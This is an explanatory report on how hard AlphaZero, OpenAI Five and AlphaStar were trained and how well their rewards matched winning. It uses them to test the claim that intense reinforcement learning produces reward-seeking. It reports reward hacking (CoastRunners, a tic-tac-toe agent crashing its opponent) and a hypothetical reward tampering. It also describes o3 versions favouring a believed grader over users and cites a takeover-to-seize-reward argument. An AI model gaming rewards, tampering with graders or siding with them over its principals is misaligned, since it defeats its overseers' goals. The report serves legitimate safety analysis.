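# What AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar show about intense training and reward-seeking

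## The three game-playing systems and the argument drawn from them

AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar are game-playing programs that the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI introduced between 2017 and 2019. They learned largely by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring rule gives a program's actions a number called the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the program to make higher rewards more likely. AlphaZero and OpenAI Five beat the reigning champions of their games, and AlphaStar reached the top league of human players in StarCraft II.

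People who study the risks of AI are interested in these programs because of a long-standing worry about reinforcement learning. The worry is that a system trained heavily enough might come to pursue the reward itself rather than the job its designers wanted done. All three programs were trained very heavily, and the published accounts of them don't describe this happening. How far that record applies to other systems, especially today's language models, depends partly on what a reward does during training.

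### Reinforcement learning in a game of chess

In a program learning chess, the *policy* is the rule for choosing actions from what the program observes. Here, the policy is a neural network that takes in the board position and outputs a probability for each move. An *episode* is one full game. When it ends, the training code turns the result into the *reward*, which for AlphaZero was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Capturing a queen earns nothing by itself. An *update* then changes the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behavior, in a direction that should make good results more likely.

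A single number at the end of a long game gives little guidance, because it doesn't show which moves mattered. A *value network* helps by predicting the eventual result from a given position. Suppose at move 20 it predicts +0.2 for White, a slight edge, and White goes on to win, which counts as +1. The prediction was 0.8 too low, so the update raises the estimate for that position and similar ones. After enough games, the prediction for a player drops as soon as that player blunders, long before the game ends.

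Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, put both jobs into one network, which outputs move probabilities **p** and a predicted result v. Training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the quantity

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result. The first term is the squared error of the forecast, 0.64 in the example above. In the second, **π** is the set of move probabilities that comes out of a tree search, a procedure for looking ahead through possible moves before acting, so this term pulls the network's unaided choices toward the ones it reaches after looking ahead. The last term discourages very large parameters. The reward enters the formula directly in one place, as z. The network's input is the board position, never the reward, and a finished AlphaZero can play chess without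 anyone computing a reward at all.

The learner also needs an opponent. In *self-play*, it plays against copies or past versions of itself, so its opponents improve at the same rate as it does. Ilya Sutskever, then research director at OpenAI, said in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) that the opponent immediately uses each of the program's discoveries against it, so the program must keep improving.

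### The three systems

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, released AlphaZero in December 2017 and published a full evaluation a year later. The same algorithm learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), starting each time from the rules and random play. In its best-known result, AlphaZero played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, a champion chess program, winning 155, losing six and drawing the rest (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *AlphaZero*, 2018). The name refers to both the training method and the three separate players it produced, one for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

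OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy a structure in each other's base. Matches last about 45 minutes, and each side sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a single training run from June 2018 to April 2019. On 13 April 2019 the system beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. That percentage is slightly inflated because 3,140 of the wins were games that the human side abandoned, often when it was losing. The match against OG used a restricted version of Dota 2, with 17 of its 117 characters.

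AlphaStar, also from DeepMind, played StarCraft II, a real-time war game in which each player runs an economy and commands hundreds of units. It first learned to imitate recorded human games, rather than starting from random play, and then trained by reinforcement learning against a "league" of other agents, some of which existed only to find its weaknesses. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reports that AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's official matchmaking service, reached Grandmaster level with all three playable races and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (30 October 2019), adds that a preliminary version had challenged two of the world's top players that January.

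### Reward-seeking, reward hacking and reward tampering

A definition of reward-seeking must require more than high scores, since any well-trained agent gets those. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader, meaning whatever scores its output, and conditions its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards. The definition was written for language models, but it also applies to game-playing systems if "grader" covers the whole reward process, including any code, people or models that compute and record the reward. Under this definition, a chess network that wins every game is not a reward-seeker if it has no representation of that process.

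A made-up game helps distinguish this from two related ideas. In it, an agent must keep a lighthouse lit through the night by carrying oil up the stairs, and the scoring code adds a point whenever the oil in the lamp rises past the halfway mark.

*Reward hacking* is earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. The lighthouse agent does this if it learns to tip the oil out and pour it back in, earning a point each time while the lamp stays dark. It can learn this by trial and error, without any concept of points.

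*Reward tampering* is changing the reward process to receive more reward. Suppose a bug lets any player who drops an oil can on the seventh stair overwrite the memory cell that holds the score. An agent that exploits the bug to write a higher score has tampered with its reward, and the score no longer depends on whether its lamp is lit.

To illustrate reward-seeking, suppose the bug is fixed and the scoring code gives reward for every hour the lamp burns. An agent that keeps the lamp burning until dawn might be aiming for a lit lamp, or it might have a model of the scoring code and expect a lit lamp to be rewarded. Only the second agent is a reward-seeker, and nobody could tell the two apart by watching them on an ordinary night. But if the agent came to believe that the code now rewarded darkness, while the task stayed the same, a reward-seeker would let the lamp go out. Højmark and colleagues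 apply this test to language models by training two copies of a model on documents that imply opposite grader preferences and comparing how the copies then behave.

The notions can overlap, but none implies the others. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* describes a real case of reward hacking in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The agent learned to circle endlessly, crashing into targets that gave points, and never finished the race. Højmark and colleagues explicitly exclude this case from reward-seeking because nothing suggests that the agent represented a grader. They do count hacking by a model that knows about its grader and deliberately exploits it, though they concede that the boundary is not sharp, since such awareness comes in degrees. Their definition covers both models that seek reward for its own sake and models that want a grader's approval to serve some further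 goal, such as avoiding modification.

### The argument

Some theoretical work predicts that strong enough reinforcement learning leads an agent to tamper with its reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) argues that an agent powerful enough to take over the world could intervene in how its reward is provided and keep it at the maximum permanently, and that this is the correct behavior for a reward maximizer. The prediction assumes that training produces an agent that maximizes expected reward, and researchers disagree about whether it does. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists competing forecasts: that powerful AIs will learn to pursue reward for its own sake, that reward instead shapes a collection of habits tied to particular contexts, or that training may leave an AI with an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Redwood Research's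 *Fitness-Seekers* explains that the first forecast is appealing because pursuing reward is a simple goal that gets an agent to high reward without unnecessary intermediate reasoning.

Game-playing agents come up in this dispute mostly as passing examples. In online exchanges, some alignment researchers have cited AlphaZero's imperfect chess as a sign that trained agents do not maximize reward even in training, while others have replied that AlphaZero is an exception because it plans ahead by search. The essay *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* draws nearly the opposite lesson from game agents, arguing that algorithms of this kind tend to ruthlessly maximize whatever reward the programmer wrote down. Its example is an agent for five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board, which won by requesting moves so far away that the opposing program crashed. The essay says such agents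 do no real harm because the game confines them and they have no idea that anything exists outside it.

The tic-tac-toe case is weaker evidence against the game-playing record than it first appears. An evolutionary algorithm produced that agent, and the scoring code counted an opponent's crash as a win, so the reward and the task had already come apart. A defender of the record can say that trouble is to be expected there, and that AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar show what happens when the two stay together. None of these works lays that defense out from start to finish. As a reconstruction, it has four premises:

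1. The three systems underwent very intense optimization, meaning that training pushed them hard toward higher reward.
2. Their reward matched the task. Among the behaviors each agent could reach, more reward always meant that it had done better at winning the game by its rules.
3. They had no exposed reward channel: none of their actions could alter the reward process itself.
4. They did not become reward-seekers.

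Therefore, intense optimization alone does not produce reward-seeking when the reward matches the task and the agent has no exposed reward channel.

The first three premises concern how engineers built and ran the systems, and published descriptions can largely settle them. Premise 2 looks easiest to grant for a board game. Quanta Magazine noted in 2018 that a game's goal fits in one line of code, whereas a self-driving car needs an objective that weighs prompt delivery against traffic law and human life. But OpenAI Five's reward also counted events short of victory, such as gathering resources, so the match between its reward and winning has to be shown. Premise 4 is about what the networks learned, and the available evidence is mostly how they played. This is a problem because an agent with a perfectly matched reward and no way to reach the scoring code would play to win whether it cared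 about winning or about reward.

The conclusion as worded can be read as several claims of quite different strength. The most modest is that intense training is not sufficient by itself to produce a reward-seeker. A single system that trained hard and did not become one is enough to refute the view that hard enough training always does this. The argument for this claim depends only on premises 1 and 4, which must both hold for just one of the three programs. If AlphaZero's search turned out to amount to pursuing reward, OpenAI Five or AlphaStar could still be the counterexample.

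A much bolder reading is that intensity is harmless whenever premises 2 and 3 hold, in the narrow sense that the training does not produce reward-seeking, whatever other dangers the agent may pose. This is a claim about every possible system that meets the two conditions, and three examples are not enough to establish it. Besides having a matched reward and a closed channel, each player learned a single game, and none had any evident source of information about the process that was training it. Either fact might be the reason that no reward-seeking appeared. To rule that out, a defender must explain why the two conditions would prevent reward-seeking in general. The obvious explanation, that reward-seeking brings no extra reward under those conditions, shows only why training would not favor it. Training would not remove it either, because, as Højmark and colleagues note, a reward-seeker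 that correctly anticipates the grader also gets high reward.

The reading that matters most in practice is that intense training is *harmless for today's language models under the same conditions*. This is a special case of the general claim, but the evidence for it is less direct. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of human text. Some of that text is about reinforcement learning, graders and test scripts, so the model may already have the concepts that a reward-seeker needs. Højmark and colleagues studied successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from one reinforcement-learning run and found that later versions sided more with what they believed the grader wanted, against the wishes of users or developers. This seems to point the other way, but it counts against the claim about language models only if the rewards in that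 run matched the tasks and the model could not alter its grader.

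## How hard the three systems were optimized

Premise 1 is that training pushed the three systems very hard toward higher reward. The argument depends on how strongly and how often reward changed each network, and the three training procedures differ a good deal in this. The runs were expensive for their time, but expense is a poor measure of how hard training pushed the networks. A run can use nearly all its computing power to generate games, and engineers can spend months on a network that a better setup would have produced in weeks.

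### AlphaZero: copying its own search

Before each move of a training game, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations, each following a line of play from the current position with the network's guidance. It counts how many simulations began with each legal move, converts the counts into probabilities **π**, and samples its move from them. A little random noise added to the network's suggestions makes the program try moves it would otherwise neglect. The same network plays both sides. When the game ends, the training code labels every position in the game with the final result z.

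While thousands of chips play, a much smaller group trains the network. These chips take batches of 4,096 stored positions and adjust the parameters to reduce the loss given in the previous section. The middle term of the loss, −**π**ᵀ log **p**, pushes the network's move probabilities toward the search's. Suppose a position has two legal moves, the search divided its simulations 70–30 between them, and the network on its own gives them probabilities of 40% and 60%. With natural logarithms, the term is −(0.7 log 0.4 + 0.3 log 0.6), or about 0.79. Its minimum, about 0.61, occurs when the network also gives 70% and 30%.

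The network copies the search's moves whether the player went on to win or lose, so winning a game doesn't directly reinforce the moves that led to the win. The result trains the forecast v. Better forecasts lead later searches to better moves, which the network then copies. Results also affect the search directly, because a simulation that reaches the end of a game gets its score from the rules.

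Silver and colleagues made 700,000 of these updates for each game. They generated the play on 5,000 first-generation TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks), over nine hours for chess and 12 for shogi. For Go, the 2017 preprint gives 34 hours of training, while the journal version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), gives 13 days. The journal version also lowers the number of second-generation TPUs that trained the network from 64 to 16. In *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, a message to a computer Go mailing list, Yamashita (2019) pointed out that the number of Go games had also risen, from 21 million to 140 million, and asked whether this was a typo. The counts for chess and shogi stayed at 44 million and 24 million. The rest of this report uses the later figures.

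A chess game lasts about 80 moves, counting both players, so 44 million games contain about 3.5 billion positions. The 700,000 training batches had room for only 2.9 billion, so the average position was used less than once. In Go, where a game lasts about 150 moves, the batches had room for roughly one position in seven.

### OpenAI Five: proximal policy optimization at scale

Berner and colleagues trained OpenAI Five with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that needs no tree search. PPO makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward than expected. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against an older one. It chose an action every fourth frame, or about 7.5 times a second.

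The machines running the games sent off a fragment of play every 256 of these steps, about 34 seconds of game time, without waiting for the match to end. Other machines then computed an *advantage* A for each step, meaning how much better things went after the action than the value network had predicted. They adjusted the parameters to raise the average of

min(rA, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2)·A)

where r is the action's new probability divided by the probability it had when the agent took it, and "clip" holds r between 0.8 and 1.2. If an action with a probability of 10% turned out well, this quantity grows until the probability reaches 12% and then stops growing. One batch of experience can therefore move the policy only a short way, and large changes take many rounds of fresh play. Unlike in AlphaZero, the reward bears directly on every action the agent takes.

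Each update to OpenAI Five used a batch of one to three million time steps, and the system released a new version of the network every 32 updates. By 5 April 2019, eight days before the match against OG, the network had reached version 220,076, after about 7.0 million updates.

The run could last ten months only because the team could change the network without restarting training from scratch. Dota 2's publisher released new versions of the game, and the team kept adding inputs, actions and items. Training a new network each time would have cost too much, so the engineers modified the existing one, which they called surgery. When they added an input, they set its connections to zero so that the enlarged network behaved exactly like the old one until training changed those connections. When they doubled the size of the network's memory, which took the network from 44 million parameters to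 157 million, exact equivalence was impossible, so they used very small random values. After each surgery, they ran the system for several hours before letting it learn again. The agent kept its skill through more than twenty surgeries, so the optimization from earlier months carried over.

Surgery did have a drawback, as OpenAI Five plateaued well below the level its training method could reach. After the match, the team trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game and the network. Rerun took two months and about a fifth of the computing power used to train OpenAI Five, and it won more than 98% of its games against the finished OpenAI Five.

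### AlphaStar: imitation, then a league

AlphaStar's training began with 971,000 recorded games by the top 22% of human StarCraft II players. Vinyals and colleagues first trained a network to predict what the human did at each moment, then refined it on 16,000 games won by very highly rated players. Before any reinforcement learning, the resulting agents already ranked above 84% of human players.

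Twelve copies then entered the league, four for each of the game's three playable races. Each group of four had one *main agent*, the kind that later played humans online; one *main exploiter*, which trained only to beat the main agents; and two *league exploiters*, which looked for strategies that no player in the league could counter. The main agent spent 35% of its games on self-play and half on past players in the league, with harder opponents chosen more often. The remaining 15% were against old opponents it used to beat but no longer could, and against strong past exploiters. The system periodically saved a frozen copy of each agent as a new opponent, and by the end the league had produced almost 900 players.

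AlphaStar's updates, like OpenAI Five's, raise the probability of actions that did better than the value network predicted. They also penalize the agent for choosing actions with different probabilities from the imitation network's. This penalty applied throughout training, so it kept pushing the agent toward human play even when the reward favored something else. The training code also regularly reset the exploiters to the imitation network, which further limited their optimization. Only the main agents trained without interruption for the full 44 days.

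| | AlphaZero (chess) | AlphaZero (Go) | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | Random | Random | Random | Trained to imitate humans |
| Hardware | 5,000 TPUs for play, 16 for updates | 5,000 TPUs for play, 16 for updates | 480–1,536 GPUs for updates, 500–1,440 GPUs and 80,000–172,800 CPUs for play | 32 TPUs for each of 12 agents, plus CPUs |
| Duration | 9 hours | 13 days | 180 days over ten months | 44 days |
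| Games | 44 million | 140 million | About 500 million (estimate) | Tens of millions per agent (estimate) |
| Updates | 700,000 | 700,000 | About 7 million | No total given |
| Data per update | 4,096 positions | 4,096 positions | 1–3 million time steps | 512 sequences of play |
| Final strength | 155 wins, 6 losses in 1,000 games against Stockfish | Won 61% of games against its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero | Beat the world champions 2–0 | Rated 5,835 to 6,275, depending on race; above 99.8% of ranked players |

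Two of the game counts are estimates. OpenAI put OpenAI Five's experience at about 45,000 years of play, or about 530 million games if each lasted 45 minutes. The number of updates is consistent with this, since 45,000 years at 7.5 steps a second is about 10 trillion steps, and seven million updates on one to three million steps each come to 7 to 21 trillion. For AlphaStar, Vinyals and colleagues report that the training hardware for each agent processed about 50,000 steps a second and used each piece of data twice, which gives around 95 billion distinct steps over 44 days. An agent that acts every 0.37 seconds takes about 1,600 steps in a ten-minute game, so each agent would have played around 60 million games.

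### Measuring the intensity

#### Computing power

The most common measure is compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a training run performs. Berner and colleagues give OpenAI Five's as 770 petaflop/s-days, give or take 50. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so

770 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 ≈ 6.7 × 10²² operations.

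This figure covers only the updates, which made up roughly 30% of the cost of the run. About as many GPUs again were used to choose the agent's actions during play, and including them would bring the total to around 10²³.

For AlphaZero, the total depends far more on whether one counts the computation used to generate games or only the training updates. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) lists layer sizes for the same network design, which imply that evaluating one chess position takes about 3 billion operations. At 800 simulations a move and 80 moves a game, 44 million games need close to 3 trillion evaluations, or roughly 8 × 10²¹ operations. The updates processed only 2.9 billion positions. If training on a position takes three times as much computation as evaluating it, a common rule of thumb, the updates used 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, about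 0.3% of the total.

By Berner and colleagues' measure, which leaves out self-play, OpenAI Five used more than 2,000 times as much compute as AlphaZero did in chess. If self-play is included, AlphaZero's Go run used nearly 3 × 10²³ operations, probably more than OpenAI Five. These figures could easily be off by a factor of two, but that is too small to explain the difference of several hundredfold between the two ways of counting.

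AlphaStar's hardware implies about 2 × 10²³ operations for the whole league, assuming the chips ran at a third of their top speed. Half of the chips handled updates. Dividing the total among twelve agents gives under 2 × 10²² each. Dividing it this way is a judgment call, because training the exploiters also gave the main agents harder opponents.

Compute is also a poor guide to what training achieves. Rerun already shows this, and Liu and Wang's program QZero is a more extreme case. It learned Go from scratch in five months on seven consumer GPUs, without any search during training, and reached a level comparable to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that became famous for beating top Go professionals. Anyone who judged QZero by its hardware alone would conclude that it had barely been trained. AlphaGo was weaker than AlphaZero, though, so the comparison with AlphaZero is inexact.

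#### Updates and scored games

The number of updates is a closer measure of how hard a system was pushed, since reward changes the network only through updates. OpenAI Five made ten times as many updates as AlphaZero, and each of its updates used hundreds of times more data. But updates are not equal in effect. In small-scale tests, Berner and colleagues found that an eightfold larger batch let the agent reach a given skill in about 2.5 times fewer updates, so most of the extra data added little. They also found that extra updates on the same data can do harm. Using each piece of data two or three times instead of once could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the agent from learning to play competently at all.

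Another measure is the number of scored episodes, meaning games that ended with a result. In each one, a behavior could earn more or less than its alternatives. OpenAI Five again has the most, with about 500 million games, followed by AlphaZero's Go run with 140 million. AlphaZero's chess run is near the bottom with 44 million, in the same range as a single AlphaStar agent. However, this measure counts a 45-minute match with 20,000 decisions the same as an 80-move chess game, although the two provide very different amounts of feedback.

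#### Information in the reward

Feedback can be measured in bits. A result with three equally likely outcomes carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of information, and no three-way result can carry more on average. The most that AlphaZero could have received from the final results of its chess games is therefore

44,000,000 × 1.585 ≈ 70 million bits,

or about 8.7 megabytes, the size of a few photographs. The same sum for shogi gives 38 million bits. Go games under the usual scoring have no draws, so a result carries at most one bit, and 140 million games carry at most 140 million bits.

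The true amounts must be lower. If 90% of games end in a draw and the rest split evenly between wins and losses, a result carries only 0.57 bits on average, and a value network that can often foresee the winner reduces the news in it further. AlphaZero's chess network has over 22 million parameters, so the final results supply at most about three bits for each. Most of what the network learned must have come from the rules of chess, by way of the search. (The calculation leaves out the endings that AlphaZero met inside its simulations, which also carried information about who wins from where.)

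OpenAI Five's reward gave far more information, because it included events during the match as well as the result. Its 500 million games contained about 10 trillion steps. If only one step in a thousand provided one bit, the total would still be over a hundred times AlphaZero's maximum in chess. AlphaStar is closer to AlphaZero on this measure, because its reward was based on a win, draw or loss at the end of each game, with some extra reward for following human strategies.

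This measure bears most directly on whether training could produce a reward-seeker, because training can't favor one policy over another unless their rewards differ. AlphaZero's small total suggests that its reward had limited power to shape the fine details of what the network learned, even though it became extremely strong.

#### Distance from the starting network

A training run might also count as intense if it changes the network a lot. AlphaZero and OpenAI Five started from random parameters and ended at champion level, so nearly all of their competence came from training with reward. AlphaStar had much less left to learn from reward, because it already played better than most humans after imitation. Its average rating still rose a lot, from about 3,700 after imitation to about 6,050 at the end of training.

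In tests that Vinyals and colleagues ran on a smaller version of AlphaStar, reinforcement learning improved the agent most when it was penalized for drifting away from human play. They measured strength in Elo points, where a higher rating means a stronger player. An agent trained only to imitate humans was rated 936. Reinforcement learning from that starting point raised the rating to 1,400 with the penalty, but only to 1,020 without it. An agent that learned without any human data reached just 149. Each run was short by the standards of the full league, so more training might have narrowed these gaps.

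#### Closeness to the highest possible reward

Perhaps the most natural test is how close the finished agent came to the maximum reward. Self-play makes this hard to measure because when two copies of an agent play each other, one side's win is the other's loss, so their average result is always zero, no matter how good they become. Measuring the agent's performance therefore requires an outside opponent.

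AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish, lost six and drew 839, for an average reward of about +0.15. That may be closer to the ceiling than it looks, because many experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, in which case a flawless opponent would hold any player to 0 at best. AlphaZero also kept training well past the level of its rivals. It overtook Stockfish after 300,000 updates, with more than half of its training still to come.

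OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its public games but lost almost every game to Rerun, so it fell much further short of the maximum reward. Perhaps 180 of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on AlphaStar's server were rated above it. The three games can't be compared exactly, but AlphaZero seems to have come closest to its maximum reward. It did so with a tenth as many updates as OpenAI Five and a reward that carried only a tiny fraction as much information.

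How the three systems rank thus depends heavily on the measure. OpenAI Five ranks first on updates, scored games and information, while AlphaZero ranks first on closeness to the maximum. On compute, AlphaZero's Go run can rank near the bottom or at the top.

### Beside today's language models

*Estimation*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, notes that developers often don't report their training compute directly, so outsiders have to estimate it. The total for a language model also includes the initial training on human text, but only the reinforcement learning that follows is comparable to the game runs.

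A model's total training compute sets an upper limit on how much went to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI put the largest known training run, as of July 2026, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. This is about 7,500 times OpenAI Five's 6.7 × 10²². If reinforcement learning made up just 0.013% of Grok 4's training compute, it matched OpenAI Five's total. At 1%, it used 75 times as much, and at 10%, 750 times. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute behind leading language models has grown roughly fivefold each year since 2020, so the largest runs have probably moved further ahead since. The game systems would still count as large by this standard only if reinforcement learning's share were very small.

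More compute does not necessarily mean more scored episodes, though. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters uses 5 × 10²⁴ operations for reinforcement learning, 1% of Grok 4's total. By the usual rule of thumb, writing and then training on one token (a word or part of a word) takes about eight operations per parameter. If each answer is 10,000 tokens long, the run can score about 600 million answers, slightly more than the number of games OpenAI Five played. If each episode takes a million tokens, the run can score only about six million episodes, fewer than the number of chess games AlphaZero played. If the grader marks each of those episodes only as passed or failed, they provide at most six million bits of information, less than a tenth of AlphaZero's maximum in chess.

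Each game system also used all its episodes to train on one task. A language model's training may spread the same number over thousands of kinds of problem, so a quirk that increases reward on only one kind gets far less reinforcement than an equally useful quirk would in chess. But a strategy that increases reward on every kind is reinforced across all of them, so the total number of episodes is the relevant measure for it.

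The three runs still count as intense by number of updates and scored games, but no longer by compute, and they can't rule out effects that appear only at the scale of the largest language models. AlphaZero learned from tens of millions of results in a single game, and OpenAI Five from hundreds of millions, both starting from scratch. That supports premise 1 for these two systems in the sense that the modest version of the argument needs, which is that reward shaped a network heavily and over a long period. AlphaStar is the weakest of the three examples. Its training was long and its league was demanding, but much of its skill came from imitation, and the penalty continued to discourage strategies that strayed far from human play.

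## How closely the reward matched winning the game

An agent can play well despite a flaw in its reward. If the flaw increases the reward only in situations that rarely come up, the agent still wins and nobody notices. Testing premise 2, that each system's reward matched its task, therefore requires checking how the reward ranks all the policies an agent could reach, not just how well the finished agent played.

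### A definition of reward-task match

Let J_R(π) be the average reward that a policy π earns per game, and J_T(π) its average success at the task, both against the same opponents. The reward *matches* the task on a set of reachable policies if the set contains no two policies π and π′ for which

J_R(π) > J_R(π′) but J_T(π) < J_T(π′).

In other words, no reachable policy earns more reward than another while doing the task worse. A policy may still earn extra reward for something that makes no difference to the task. A reward that is always zero would meet the definition, so a useful reward must also be higher for some policies than for others.

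In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a pair of reward functions with this property *unhackable*. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values each clean room at 1. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because leaving out the kitchen never reverses the owner's ranking. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because the robot earns more by cleaning just the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms.

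The condition gets much harder to meet once policies can involve chance. Suppose reward and task success are each scaled so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, and some policy scores 0.6 on reward but 0.4 on the task. A second policy flips a coin before each game and plays either the best policy or the worst. It averages 0.5 on both scales, so it ranks below the first policy on reward but above it on the task. To rule out such disagreements, every policy must score the same on both scales, so the reward must rank policies exactly as the task does. Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for policies that randomize each action separately, and it holds even among policies that all earn close to the highest reward. A neural network can't represent every possible policy, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the game systems, but it suggests that a reward that only resembles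 winning is unlikely to meet the condition.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that this standard is too strict to be useful and proposes a more lenient one. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states it, the designers pick a reference policy, under which the reward must correlate with success at the task. The reward is hackable if the policy that maximizes it does worse at the task than the reference policy. For a game, the reference policy might be a program that imitates human players.

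### AlphaZero

In Go, AlphaZero comes very close to passing the strict test. With no draws, a policy that wins with probability p earns an average reward of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1,

which goes up exactly when p does.

Because chess has draws, how closely the reward matched the task depends on what counts as the task. A player who wins half its games and loses the other half averages a reward of 0, while one who wins 10% and draws the rest averages 0.1. The second player earns more reward, although the first wins five times as often. This is a mismatch if the task is to win as many games as possible, but the reward ranks all players correctly if the task is to score well under tournament rules, which give half a point for a draw.

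Silver and colleagues also describe a small departure from the rules that could affect only unusually long games. Their training code stopped chess and shogi games that ran too long and recorded them as draws, so a player with a slow but certain win could receive no reward for it. It scored overlong Go games by the Tromp-Taylor rules, which treat every stone still on the board as alive.

### OpenAI Five

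Berner and colleagues wanted OpenAI Five to win as often as possible against professional players, but they trained it on a *shaped reward*, which also paid for events along the way. The result alone gives little guidance over a match of 20,000 actions. These are the main entries:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 | Whole team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Whole team |
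| Taking the Aegis, an item that revives its holder | 5 | Whole team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Whole team |
| Losing the courier, which carries items | −2 | Whole team |
| Dying | −1 | One hero |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | One hero |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per point | One hero |
| Gaining or losing health | 2 for a full bar | One hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | One hero |
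| Being in the wrong part of the map early on | −0.15 per second | One hero |

Killing an enemy brings a lot of gold and experience, which also earn reward, so the engineers subtracted 0.6 for each kill to stop the total from getting too large.

The training code multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6^(T/10), where T is the number of minutes played. Before this scaling, destroying a barracks earns more than winning the match. At minute 45 the factor is about 0.1, so a barracks earns only 0.6. The engineers added the factor because heroes grow so powerful during a match that late events would otherwise have dominated training.

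The code then subtracted the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward, which made the total zero-sum. In self-play the same network controls both teams, so without the subtraction it could have earned more reward by letting both sides collect gold instead of fighting.

Finally, teammates shared their rewards. If a hero earned ρᵢ and the team's average was ρ̄, the hero received

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄,

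where the engineers called τ "team spirit". Suppose one hero earns 1 and its four teammates earn nothing, so the average is 0.2. With τ = 0.3, the setting early in training, that hero receives 0.76 and each teammate 0.06. With τ = 1, all five receive 0.2. A low value made it easier for each hero to learn basic skills, but it could also reward a hero for taking gold that a teammate needed more. The engineers raised τ to 1 over the course of training.

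A made-up endgame shows how this reward could still rank a worse policy above a better one. Suppose a team can end the match at minute 30 with certain victory. It could instead keep the enemy trapped for ten more minutes, with each hero collecting 300 more gold a minute than its opponents, and lose one game in 20 to a comeback. After the time factor, the extra gold adds about 3.0 to each hero's reward. The comebacks lower the expected reward by 0.5, since a loss gives −5 instead of 5. If rewards are simply added up, stalling earns more reward, although the team wins less often.

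Training also gave less weight to rewards that came later. At the longest horizon OpenAI Five used, 14 minutes, the quick win is worth 5 and stalling about 4.4. If each hero also gained 400 more experience points a minute than its opponents, stalling would again be worth more than the quick win. The reward therefore fails the strict test if stalls like this are possible.

Designers can avoid such problems with *potential-based shaping*, which assigns a number to every state of the game and rewards the agent only for changes in that number, so an agent gains nothing by leaving a state and returning to it. OpenAI Five's health reward works roughly like this, because a hero that loses health and heals again ends up with about the same total reward as before. The gold reward doesn't, because a hero keeps the reward even after spending or losing the gold. Berner and colleagues modeled their reward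 loosely on potential-based shaping and acknowledge that its guarantees don't apply.

Nobody can run the lenient test in full, because nobody knows which policy would earn the most shaped reward. But training found a policy that beat the world champions, so raising the shaped reward that far also improved play. In a small-scale experiment, Berner and colleagues removed every reward except the one for winning or losing. The agent learned much more slowly, but it reached a skill rating of 155, compared with 100 for a hand-coded program. So the extra rewards seem mainly to have sped up learning rather than taught a different goal.

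OpenAI Five is therefore a poor example of what happens when the reward exactly matches winning. A defender of the argument could still say that if OpenAI Five did not become a reward-seeker even though its reward only roughly matched winning, an exact match may not be necessary to prevent reward-seeking.

### AlphaStar

AlphaStar's basic reward was the result of the game, as in AlphaZero. Vinyals and colleagues weighted late and early wins equally, to reflect the true goal of winning, but they also added rewards for something other than winning.

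These *pseudo-rewards* encouraged the main agents to follow strategies from human games. For some training games, the system picked a human player's record, which listed the first 20 units and buildings the player made and everything that appeared over the whole game. One pseudo-reward used the edit distance between the human's opening and the agent's, which is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list into the other. Another used the Hamming distance between their full-game lists, which is the number of entries on which they differ. Each type was active a quarter of the time. An agent that was given a weak human opening could therefore earn more reward by following it, even if that made it lose more often.

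The designers accepted this mismatch because random exploration would almost never discover strategies such as building an air force and using it well. In other training games the agent was free to choose its own strategy, and this unrestricted version played humans online.

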